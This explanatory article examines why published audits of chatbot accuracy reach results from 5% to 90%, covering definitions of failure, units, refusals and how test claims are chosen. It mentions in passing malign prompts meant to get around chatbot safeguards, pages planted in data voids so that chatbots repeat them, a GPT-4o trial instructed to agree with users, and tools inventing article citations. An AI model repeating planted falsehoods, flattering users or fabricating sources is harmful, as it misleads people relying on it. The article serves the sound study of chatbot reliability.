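# Why independent audits of chatbot accuracy disagree, and how to reconcile them

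## What an accuracy audit does and how far published results differ

In an accuracy audit, an outside party types prompts into chatbots, grades the answers for factual accuracy and publishes the result. Chatbots are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, that answer typed questions in prose, often after searching the web. Newsrooms, fact-checking charities, universities and companies run these audits because so many people now go to chatbots for facts. Roughly a quarter of American adults use one daily, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) of chatbots' answers about elections.

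The public usually sees an audit's result as a single percentage. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the share of failed answers ranges from about 5% to 90%. Much of that spread comes from choices auditors make before they see any answers. Someone who knows how each choice affects the result can work out why two audits conflict and which one is relevant to their decision. They can also commission an audit that others can compare with their own.

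### One prompt from start to finish

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery that is a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Outlets and accounts aligned with the Kremlin then spread the claim that Ukraine had caused the damage. That claim became one item in an audit by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods and rates news sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* gives enough detail to trace this item through the whole audit.

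This type of audit starts from a claim, a single statement that can be true or false. Here the claim is that Ukraine bombed the monastery. NewsGuard supplied 15 such false claims, which Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025.

Next, the auditors turn the claim into a prompt. NPR and NewsGuard wrote two for each story, a neutral prompt that asks whether the claim is true and a leading prompt that assumes it is. The leading prompt for this story asked why Ukraine bombed the monastery. In mid-July, NewsGuard entered all 30 prompts by hand into six chatbots with web access and collected 180 answers. Gemini replied that the monastery claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign".

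To grade that reply, a rater (a person who grades answers) needs an answer key (the reference facts) and a rubric (the written grading rules). NewsGuard's own fact-checks served as the answer key. NPR's rubric had three yes-or-no questions. Did the opening of the answer directly challenge the false premise or, for a neutral prompt, give an accurate yes or no? Did the body accurately analyse the premise or its sourcing at any point? Did the answer reach the correct conclusion? An answer counted as a debunk if all three were yes, a complete fail if all three were no, and "muddled" otherwise. NPR checked the gist and the central facts, not every sentence, so a chatbot could reject the monastery story, get a minor detail wrong and still pass.

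NPR then counted the results. The chatbots all rejected the premise about the monastery, and across the whole set they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures along with the complete fails, which puts the failure rate at about a quarter. If it had counted only the complete fails, the same 180 answers would have given a lower rate. NPR had just as much choice in the other steps. It could have picked different stories, dropped the leading prompts or checked every sentence.

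### The range of published results

*Introducing NewsBench*, from the American start-up Forum AI, reported a result near the top of the range, a 90% chance that an answer about the 2026 midterm elections would have a material flaw. Forum AI defined a material flaw as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. An audit for the group Innovating for the Public Good, which covered the same elections, reported a result near the bottom, with clear factual errors in 5.1% of answers (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions on the day's BBC news, and the best one got only about 4% of them wrong.

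Most other results fall in between. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims from the news. Its prompts are neutral, leading, or malign, meaning that they try to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and more than 28% of the time in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) announced the next round without a headline percentage.

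Public broadcasters graded answers about the news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Health researchers tested medical answers in a study for the journal *BMJ Open*, which BMJ summarises in *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). The financial technology firm Saturn tested money questions for *Artificial Authority* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact gave no overall rate in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* and called the picture mixed, with many reliable answers.

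| Auditor | Tested (or published) | What the auditor asked | What counted as failure | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,100 multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC news; 6 chatbots | A wrong option | 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot |
| Innovating for the Public Good, in Gardner | October 2026 | Voters' questions from Google autocomplete; 7 AI platforms | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
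| NPR with NewsGuard | July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 state-backed false stories; 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | About a quarter |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news; 11 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | More than 28% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 false claims in the news; 10 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 35% |
| EBU and BBC | Published October 2025 | News questions in 14 languages; 4 chatbots | At least one significant issue, such as accuracy, sourcing or context | Almost half |
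| *BMJ Open*, in BMJ | February 2025 | 50 health questions; 5 chatbots | Advice that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm | Half |
| Saturn | Published September 2026 | 121 financial questions, five times each; 17 current models | Lack of any required figure, rule, warning or deadline | 57% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Election questions, from a set of 3,136 news prompts; 4 chatbots | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |
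| Full Fact | 2026 | 22 factual and civic questions, daily for ten weeks | No single threshold; scores on five criteria | "Mixed" |

The 57% failure rate for financial questions comes from Saturn, which sells AI tools to financial advisers and so has a commercial interest in how badly general-purpose chatbots do. Saturn put 121 questions on pensions, tax, mortgages, debt and similar topics to 18 models, five times each, and collected more than 10,000 answers. The 57% figure excludes one retired model. An answer passed only if it included every required item (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). On hard questions, which had several parts and interacting tax rules, the models failed 88% of the time, and some failed 99% of the time (Professional Adviser, 2026, *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*). On the easiest questions,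 which needed no calculation, they failed 46% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid models 49%.

In Saturn's breakdown of the failures, 37.1% were answers that were incomplete in some unclassified way, and 18.4% were answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules made up 6.1% and out-of-date guidance 2.3%. If Saturn put each failed answer into only one category, omissions account for about 32 percentage points of the 57% failure rate, and invented rules for about 3.5. Omissions matter, because a saver can lose money by missing a deadline that the chatbot didn't mention. But the word "inaccurate" in Professional Adviser's headline blurs the difference between "wrong" and "wrong or incomplete".

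### Error, reliability and validity

If NPR had repeated its audit a week later with fifteen other false stories and a different rater, the result would probably have moved a little, up or down. This variation is random error, which comes from the particular claims, chatbot run and rater used in an audit. It shrinks as the auditor uses more claims, runs and raters. Systematic error shifts the result in the same direction every time, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. For example, if the answer key has a fact wrong, a chatbot that gets the fact right is marked wrong, however many answers the auditor collects.

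NewsGuard's monthly rounds in 2025 illustrate how large random error can be. In June, NewsGuard counted 198 debunks among 330 answers (60%), so the fail rate was 40%. That rate combined repeated falsehoods with non-responses, which are refusals and answers that give no information on the question. The rate was 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. The answers in each round were far from independent because they all came from ten claims, which NewsGuard draws from current news. With 330 independent answers, chance would rarely move the rate by more than about five points either way. But each claim carries a tenth of the total, so two unusually persuasive falsehoods can shift the rate by as much as 20 points. It seems more likely that July's claims were easier than that the chatbots improved sharply within a month and got worse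 again in the next.

An audit is reliable if a repeat would give the same result, and valid if it measures what the auditor says it measures. Random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity, so an audit can do well on one and badly on the other. Suzgun and colleagues ran their test for fourteen days with a fixed multiple-choice format and automatic scoring, so a repeat soon afterwards would probably give similar results. But the scores are much too high as a measure of what people get when they type their own questions. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, the best systems lost 11–13%. When they added false premises to the questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% fell to between 19% and 70%. The researchers describe their multiple-choice scores as an upper bound.

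An audit result's validity therefore depends on what it is claimed to show. Google objected that queries like those in NPR's audit are "rare" and do not represent normal use. That is a good objection to reading the result as the share of everyday answers that are wrong, but it has little force against NPR's actual finding, which concerned false stories from foreign states. The *BMJ Open* study used prompts written to push chatbots towards bad advice, and it acknowledges that this may have overstated how common bad advice is.

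### Three kinds of disagreement

Two audits can disagree because the auditors measured different things, because they measured the same thing with different error, or because the chatbots changed between the audits.

Differences in what auditors measured probably explain more of the spread than anything else, since a single auditor can produce much of it from one set of answers by counting different flaws. Forum AI's 90% covers three kinds of flaw. Nearly 36% of the election answers it tested contained a factual error, as did about 30% of answers across all topics, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Gardner's 5.1% rises to 10.9% when misleading claims are included. For questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The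 choice of questions also matters. Full Fact (2026) reported that no model in its benchmark repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive civic questions, but several models gave misinformation when the charity asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online.

Auditors sometimes get different results even when they use the same measure. Deutsche Welle (DW), the German international broadcaster, was one of 22 organisations in the EBU study. It found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions, compared with almost half across the whole study, and accuracy issues in 29%, compared with a fifth. The percentages alone are not enough to explain the gap. DW's journalists may have graded more strictly than their colleagues elsewhere, or the gap may be due to chance. The chatbots may also have really done worse on DW's questions, in which case the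 gap isn't an error.

Companies revise their chatbots constantly, including while an audit is under way. Google's AI search switched from written summaries to lists of links around 2 February 2026, during the study for States United's *AI and Elections*. NewsGuard saw non-responses fall from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025 as chatbots adopted live web search. An audit can also cause a change. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, the company's search engine, Bing, stopped producing AI summaries for them. Anyone who reran those queries today would find fewer failures, whether or not Bing had improved on anything else.

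The gap between Forum AI's 90% and Gardner's 5.1%, a factor of almost 18, may well mix all three. Counting only factual errors brings Forum AI's election figure down to 36%, still seven times Gardner's. Much of the remaining gap disappears when each chatbot is compared separately. Forum AI found at least one error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's, across all topics. On voting questions, Gardner reported that ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten and Claude in one in three. The two auditors asked different questions, about five months apart, so some of this agreement may be coincidence.

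## Deciding what the percentage measures

Much of the gap between Forum AI's 90% and Gardner's 5.1% arose because the two auditors counted different things. An auditor can prevent this confusion by writing down, before testing, exactly what the percentage is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) that every quantitative study should state its estimand precisely and separately from the statistical model.

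### Defining accuracy before scoring it

Even measuring a person's height involves decisions. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) ask whether hair and shoes should count, and point out that sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair. A better tape measure wouldn't settle these questions, because they are about what "height" should mean for a given purpose. Jacobs and Wallach were writing about fairness in computer systems, and they thought researchers arguing over mathematical definitions really disagreed about what fairness is. They also thought the mathematics made it harder for the people affected to take part in the debate.

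Auditors also define accuracy differently. Saturn failed any answer that left out a required deadline, while NPR passed answers that got a minor detail wrong. Even if the two auditors had used the same perfectly trained raters, their percentages would have measured different things.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this argument to generative AI and divide measurement into four levels. The top level is the background concept, which here covers everything people might mean by accuracy. The auditor narrows it to an explicit definition, tied to things a rater can observe in an answer, and uses that definition to design the instruments, such as the rubric and the rule for adding up scores. The instruments then produce the measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from the vague concept to the instruments, which makes it hard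 to know what a score measures.

A written definition also lets more people help decide what counts as accurate. A pensions adviser who knows no statistics can judge whether a missing deadline makes an answer inaccurate. The auditor can separately settle the technical question of whether the raters noticed the missing deadlines. It is hard to believe that accuracy audits "kind of work" when their results differ so widely, though Wallach and colleagues expect some people to defend existing tests that way.

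### The parts of a target quantity

To make clear what its percentage measures, an accuracy audit needs to specify five things: the chatbots, the users and their questions, the unit, what counts as a failure, and the date. Naming a chatbot isn't specific enough, because free and paid versions can perform differently, as can versions with and without web search. The unit is whatever the auditor counts, such as a claim or a whole answer.

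For example, NewsGuard's 35% measures the share of answers that repeated a false claim when ten leading chatbots responded to neutral, leading and malign prompts about false claims in the news in August 2025. In the headline of its press release, NewsGuard (2025) shortened this to "AI Models Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time". A hurried reader could take that to mean that a third of everything chatbots say about the news is false.

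The auditor should also decide whether the result describes only the questions in the test or a wider set that they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger universe of similar questions. The two estimates may be almost identical, but generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the auditor could have drawn other questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*. A company that wants a chatbot to answer the same fifty customer questions every day needs only benchmark accuracy. NewsGuard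 needs generalized accuracy because its headline is about falsehoods in the news generally.

### Four quantities called accuracy

Most people who hear that a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time probably think of **errors in ordinary use**. To estimate how often these occur, an auditor needs the questions people really ask, in the proportions they ask them. Chatbot companies have records of these questions but outsiders generally don't, so auditors use substitutes such as Google's autocomplete suggestions or lists of trending searches.

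NewsGuard and NPR measured how often chatbots repeat known falsehoods under pressure. Every prompt in their audits concerned a false story, so the failure rate applies only when a user brings one up. If, hypothetically, one question in 200 concerned such a story, a 35% failure rate on those questions would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the error rate in ordinary use.

**Support by the cited sources.** The auditor compares each statement with the pages that the chatbot cites for it. The largest such study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), examined the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and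 to check each claim against the pages its overview cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

An unsupported claim can still be true. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, largely because weather pages had updated their forecasts before the researchers' software fetched them. The researchers also didn't collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. According to NPR, Google responded that overviews sometimes draw on several pages. This explains little of the result, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages they could retrieve.

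A supported claim can also be false if the cited page is wrong. Two other studies of AI Overviews measured both correctness and support, and found that answers could have one without the other. The AI company Oumi tested overviews for the *New York Times* with SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that overviews became more accurate between Oumi's October and February rounds, while the share of correct answers that the linked sources could not verify rose from 37% to 56%.

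In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) scored overviews for 3,611 health questions against rubrics written by physicians. The correlation between an overview's citation support and its score for accuracy and completeness was practically zero (0.01), and overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that Google's system writes the answer first and looks for matching pages afterwards, though the researchers couldn't test this. An auditor checking whether health advice is correct shouldn't use citation support as a proxy.

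The supported share also differed across the three studies. It was 89% for Xu and colleagues, 67% for Oumi and 47% for Agnoli and colleagues, who raised their figure to 57% after correcting for an overly strict grader model. All three tested the same Google product, but one used trending searches, one hard trivia and one long medical queries. They also compared the overviews with different text. Xu and colleagues used the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the fragments that Google's links pointed to, so a fact elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues graded single facts, while Oumi graded whole sentences, so one unsupported detail could make a sentence count as unsupported even if it contained three supported ones.

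**Correct identification of a source.** In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports that the test used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

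Those results are bad for publishers, who depend on readers finding the original article, but they don't measure how often the tools get the news wrong. A tool could summarise an article without error and still give a broken link, and an answer with the right article and the wrong link would count as "partially incorrect" under the rubric. The researchers acknowledge that the task may not reflect typical use.

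### From claims to whole answers

The choice of unit can change a result by a factor of ten or more. In a hypothetical example, 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and every answer contains 20 claims. If errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.98^20, or 67%, so the chance of at least one error is 33%. The auditor could truthfully publish either the 2% error rate for claims or the 33% error rate for answers.

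But errors often cluster. A chatbot that relies on one outdated page may get the date, the place and the fee wrong in the same answer. The average answer in the example still contains 0.4 errors (2% of 20), but fewer answers contain any. The share of flawed answers equals the average number of errors per answer divided by the average number per flawed answer. If each flawed answer contains four errors, 10% of answers are flawed. The share could be as low as 2%, if every claim in a flawed answer is wrong, or as high as 40%, if no answer contains more than one error. Readers therefore can't work out how many answers are flawed from the claim rate alone.

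Unsupported claims cluster in this way in the AI Overviews data. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked averaged about 13 claims each, and about 11% of all claims were unsupported. If unsupported claims were independent and all overviews had the same length, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. Only 58% did, and those averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but some overviews were also much worse than others, and 64 had no supported claims at all. An audit could therefore report either 11% or 58% from the same data, depending on whether it counted claims or overviews.

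The better unit depends on how people use the answers. A newsroom that checks a chatbot's draft line by line can use the claim rate to estimate how many corrections each draft will need. A voter who acts on the whole answer should care more about the answer rate. But the answer rate rises with length. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a five-claim answer has a 10% chance of containing an error, while a 20-claim answer has a 33% chance. A company could improve its chatbot's score by shortening its answers, even if users lost information they needed. Auditors who publish an answer rate should therefore also publish the average number of claims per answer.

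### Refusals and the denominator

The denominator is the total the auditor divides by, and it matters most when chatbots decline some prompts. NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025 could support three different headlines.

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, share of all prompts | 18% | 35% |
| Non-responses, share of all prompts | 31% | 0% |
| Debunks, share of all prompts | 51% | 65% |
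| False answers, share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |
| False answers and non-responses, share of all prompts | 49% | 35% |

False answers almost doubled as a share of all prompts, from 18% to 35%. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, they rose by about a third, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. If non-responses count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard led its press release with the near-doubling and reported the fall in non-responses further down. It interprets the change as a trade-off in which live web search ended non-responses but also exposed chatbots to falsehoods on unreliable sites, including some that propagandists set up for that purpose.

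None of these comparisons can show whether chatbots became worse at telling true from false. The chatbots of 2024 may have declined the prompts they would have got wrong, in which case 26% makes them look more accurate than they were. If they had answered every prompt, their false-answer rate would have been between 18% and 49%. It would have matched the 35% of 2025 if they had got 55% of the declined prompts wrong, which is quite possible. The two rounds also used different false claims, which may not have been equally hard.

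Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on how much harm it does compared with a false answer. An auditor can make that judgement explicit by giving each refusal a weight between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as a falsehood). The weighted failure rate is then 18% plus 31% times the weight for August 2024, and 35% at any weight for August 2025. The two rates are equal at a weight of about 0.55, so the chatbots of 2025 did worse on these prompts if a refusal does less than about half the harm of a falsehood.

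A refusal does the most harm when a reliable answer exists and the user needs it. The Tow Center's excerpts were easy to find with Google, so a tool that declined was failing at something a search engine could do. The researchers still wanted tools to decline when they couldn't find the article, because the tools otherwise invented one. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined. Columbia Journalism Review also reports that the paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than their free equivalents, mainly because they declined less often. Whether the paid versions rank above the free ones therefore depends on whether the ranking counts correct answers or wrong ones.

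In other situations, declining is right. When the facts of a breaking story are unsettled, "nobody knows yet" is an accurate answer and should pass. In medicine, a confident mistake can be much worse than no answer, and Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to withhold overviews when health questions are too complex or risky. What the chatbot offers instead also matters. Gemini declined some of the Tow Center's politics-related queries but suggested trying Google Search, which is more useful to a voter than a bare refusal.

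Non-response is easy to overlook in search engines, because a user who gets no AI summary just sees the usual links. In NPR's test, Google showed a summary for all but three queries, and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half. Bing's failure rate per summary is therefore more than twice its failure rate per search. The 47% support rate from Agnoli and colleagues likewise covers only the cited statements they could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If these count as unsupported, the supported share drops to 33%.

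An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and non-responses separately. Readers can then choose their own denominator and decide how to weight refusals.

### Whether error rates predict what users believe

People worry about chatbots' errors largely because they expect users to believe the errors. Wallach and colleagues say a measurement has predictive validity if it predicts something outside itself to which it ought to be related. The error rate from an audit would have predictive validity if users of less accurate chatbots ended up with more false beliefs.

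Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues studied chatbots' effects on belief directly in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025). Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They surveyed 2,499 people just after the British general election of July 2024 and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. They then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. In the main trial, participants researched two of these topics, either with a chatbot or by searching the web, and then rated the statements again.

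Researching the statements made people believe the true ones more and the false ones less, and the researchers found no difference between chatbots and web search. In a further trial, they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to agree with what the user already believed. Participants' beliefs changed no differently from those of people who used GPT-4o without such instructions.

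These results are reassuring, but they don't prove that chatbots and search are equally good. Doing research had an effect of 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range, so the true difference could be as large as half the effect of doing research.

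The trials also compared using a chatbot with searching the web. They didn't compare chatbots of different accuracy, so they can't show whether a higher error rate leads to more false beliefs. The chatbots were older models, mostly without web search, and people had argued about the four topics for years. NewsGuard's prompts concern recent falsehoods, about which reliable information may still be scarce. A chatbot could easily improve people's knowledge of climate policy and still mislead them about last week's shelling.

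An error rate also leaves out what users would have read otherwise. NPR compared how often each tool failed to challenge a false story in any way. A search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Anyone who commissions an audit out of concern for what voters believe should therefore at least put the same questions to an ordinary search engine. To find out whether the errors change anyone's mind, they would need to test people's beliefs before and after, as Luettgau and colleagues did.

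## Choosing which claims to test and which to check

After deciding what the percentage should measure, an auditor has to choose which claims or questions to put to the chatbot and which statements in its answers to check, since an answer of a few paragraphs can easily contain a dozen. Auditors tend to call both the inputs and the statements "claims", which makes the two choices easy to confuse.

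An auditor needs a sampling frame, which is the list or population from which they draw the claims or questions to test. The result applies to the whole frame if they test every item or a random sample, but may apply only to the tested items if they pick them by hand.

### Catalogues of circulating falsehoods

NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims from its catalogue of provably false claims spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts take ten of these claims for each round, from news about politics, health, international affairs and companies, and write a neutral, a leading and a malign prompt for each. Every chatbot gets all 30 prompts, so ten chatbots produce 300 answers. The analysts sort the answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation. An answer that repeats the false claim counts as misinformation even if it urges caution.

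Results vary a lot from round to round. The table combines the figures already given for August 2024, July 2025 and August 2025 with figures for three other rounds, from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) and Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*.

| Round | False answers | Non-responses | Debunks |
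|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard announced that false answers had nearly doubled in a year after comparing August 2025 with August 2024, the month with the lowest figure in the table. Comparing July with July would have shown a fall of a third, from 30% to 20%. Because the claims change every round, we can learn little about the chatbots themselves from either comparison. Scores for single chatbots are even less reliable because each round has only 30 prompts per chatbot. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that Gemini's share of false answers rose from 7% to 17% between August 2024 and August 2025, which is a rise from two answers to five.

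The pool of claims being tested has also changed between rounds. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) covered only falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Chatbots repeated these falsehoods or failed to respond 24% of the time, but that figure doesn't belong in a series of results on each month's news.

NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes the ten claims as "significant", which suggests that analysts choose them for their importance rather than at random. The result therefore applies to falsehoods that NewsGuard considers important, at the time they are spreading. The company also sells AI developers testing and licences to its catalogue. A developer with a licence could block the catalogued claims, which would improve its chatbot's score more than the chatbot's general ability to spot falsehoods.

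Because every claim in the catalogue is false, a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Chatbots sometimes deny true claims. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when *Wired* asked several chatbots about the United States' capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, some gave wildly inaccurate answers, and one reply began "That didn't happen". An auditor can catch this error by including true claims that sound just as surprising as the false ones.

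### Claims from fact-checkers and voting guides

Fact-checkers can choose test claims from those they are already investigating. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about such claims just before it published its articles on them. The reporter on each story wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact asked the same question again after publication to see whether its article had changed the answer.

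By August Full Fact had reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. It didn't report how many answers it had checked, so nobody can turn the 39 into a failure rate. The 39 also isn't an exact count of wrong answers, because an error that four models made appears only once.

Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned images or videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. This reflects what spreads on social media and what Full Fact considers worth checking. A chatbot could do badly on these questions and still be good at explaining tax rules. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files, which could matter a great deal when most of the questions are about images. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models, and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked"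 the same claims when Google retested them. But Google retested them after Full Fact contacted it about the results, by which time Gemini could probably find the published fact-checks.

An older test, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, combined fact-checkers' claims with ordinary voters' questions. Of its 100 questions for the British general election of July 2024, 48 came from fact-checks by Full Fact and the news agency PA Media, 45 were about voting procedure and basic election facts, and seven were about policy. The researchers used every suitable question from a set of election guides and every election-related fact-check, which left them little room to pick questions the chatbots were likely to get wrong. ChatGPT answered 78% correctly and Perplexity 83%, while Gemini declined to answer 90%.

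Those percentages depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of the procedural and policy questions right but only 65% of the fact-checked claims. On the institute's mix it would score about 81%. If only one in 20 of voters' questions concerned such a claim, it would answer 93.5% of them correctly. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that its questions may not represent what the public asked.

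### Audience searches and official documents

Auditors who want to measure errors in ordinary use often start with what people search for, as Gardner's audit and Xu and colleagues did. States United used questions voters routinely ask about registration, polling places, election dates, mail voting, candidates and how officials count results. The EBU and BBC also included questions from their audiences.

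These frames are probably as close to everyday use as outsiders can get, but people use chatbots differently from search engines. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 42% of people who get news from chatbots said they ask follow-up questions, the most common use reported. An audit built from single search phrases contains no follow-ups, so its result applies only to the first answer in a conversation.

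Another approach is to generate questions from official documents. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,781 pages from the British government's website, gov.uk. A language model wrote nine questions and reference answers for each page, in the voices of imaginary citizens of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The researchers, led by the Open Data Institute in London and NASA, modelled the wording on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit, to make the questions sound natural. After cleaning, the set contained 22,066 questions on topics from childcare to immigration.

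This method gives an auditor thousands of questions with authoritative answers, and it covers subjects that journalists rarely test. But each page gets the same number of questions however many people read it, so the result applies to the contents of gov.uk, not to what citizens ask about. An auditor with access to the site's visitor numbers could correct for this by giving popular pages more weight. The reference answers also go out of date whenever the government changes a rule, as Majithia and colleagues point out.

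### Why fresh and obscure claims are harder

Within any of these frames, some claims are much harder for chatbots than others, often because of a data void, a topic on which reliable web pages are scarce or don't exist. If most of the pages a chatbot finds when it searches the web come from people spreading a falsehood, its answer may repeat the falsehood. Voids can open when news breaks or when somebody invents a name or term. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted pages in such voids and found that they surfaced in 31% of chatbots' answers.

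In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) gives two examples from NewsGuard, where she is an editor. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news outlets had covered in many languages, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a story that a Russian strike had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen. No such pilot existed, so there was almost nothing about him online before the story spread.

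Chatbots can get recent claims wrong even when those claims are prominent. In June 2025 a rumour spread that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. Six days after the rumour appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, according to Talbot and Olson. The British newspaper *The Telegraph* and an Australian news site had also published the story, and a correction was still missing, so a chatbot that trusted only established outlets could still have got it wrong.

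Full Fact's before-and-after tests show how models respond to published corrections. All the models that had got the Ryanair picture wrong gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, and some models cited its fact-checks when they corrected other errors. Listed errors fell from 33 to six, which suggests that publication helped a lot, although other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime. Even after the correction, two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real.

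*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an April 2025 audit that disputes NewsGuard's findings about the Pravda network, found that chatbots linked to Pravda sites more often when the claims were obscure. The researchers put 13 prompts to each of four chatbots eight times. Five prompts closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers (12.5%) linked to Pravda sites. Another five came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers (9%) did so. The other three concerned well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and none of the 96 answers linked to a Pravda site. Thirteen prompts are too few for precise estimates, and most of the answers with links did not endorse the false claim. Still, an auditor could change the result considerably by choosing more or less obscure claims from the same source.

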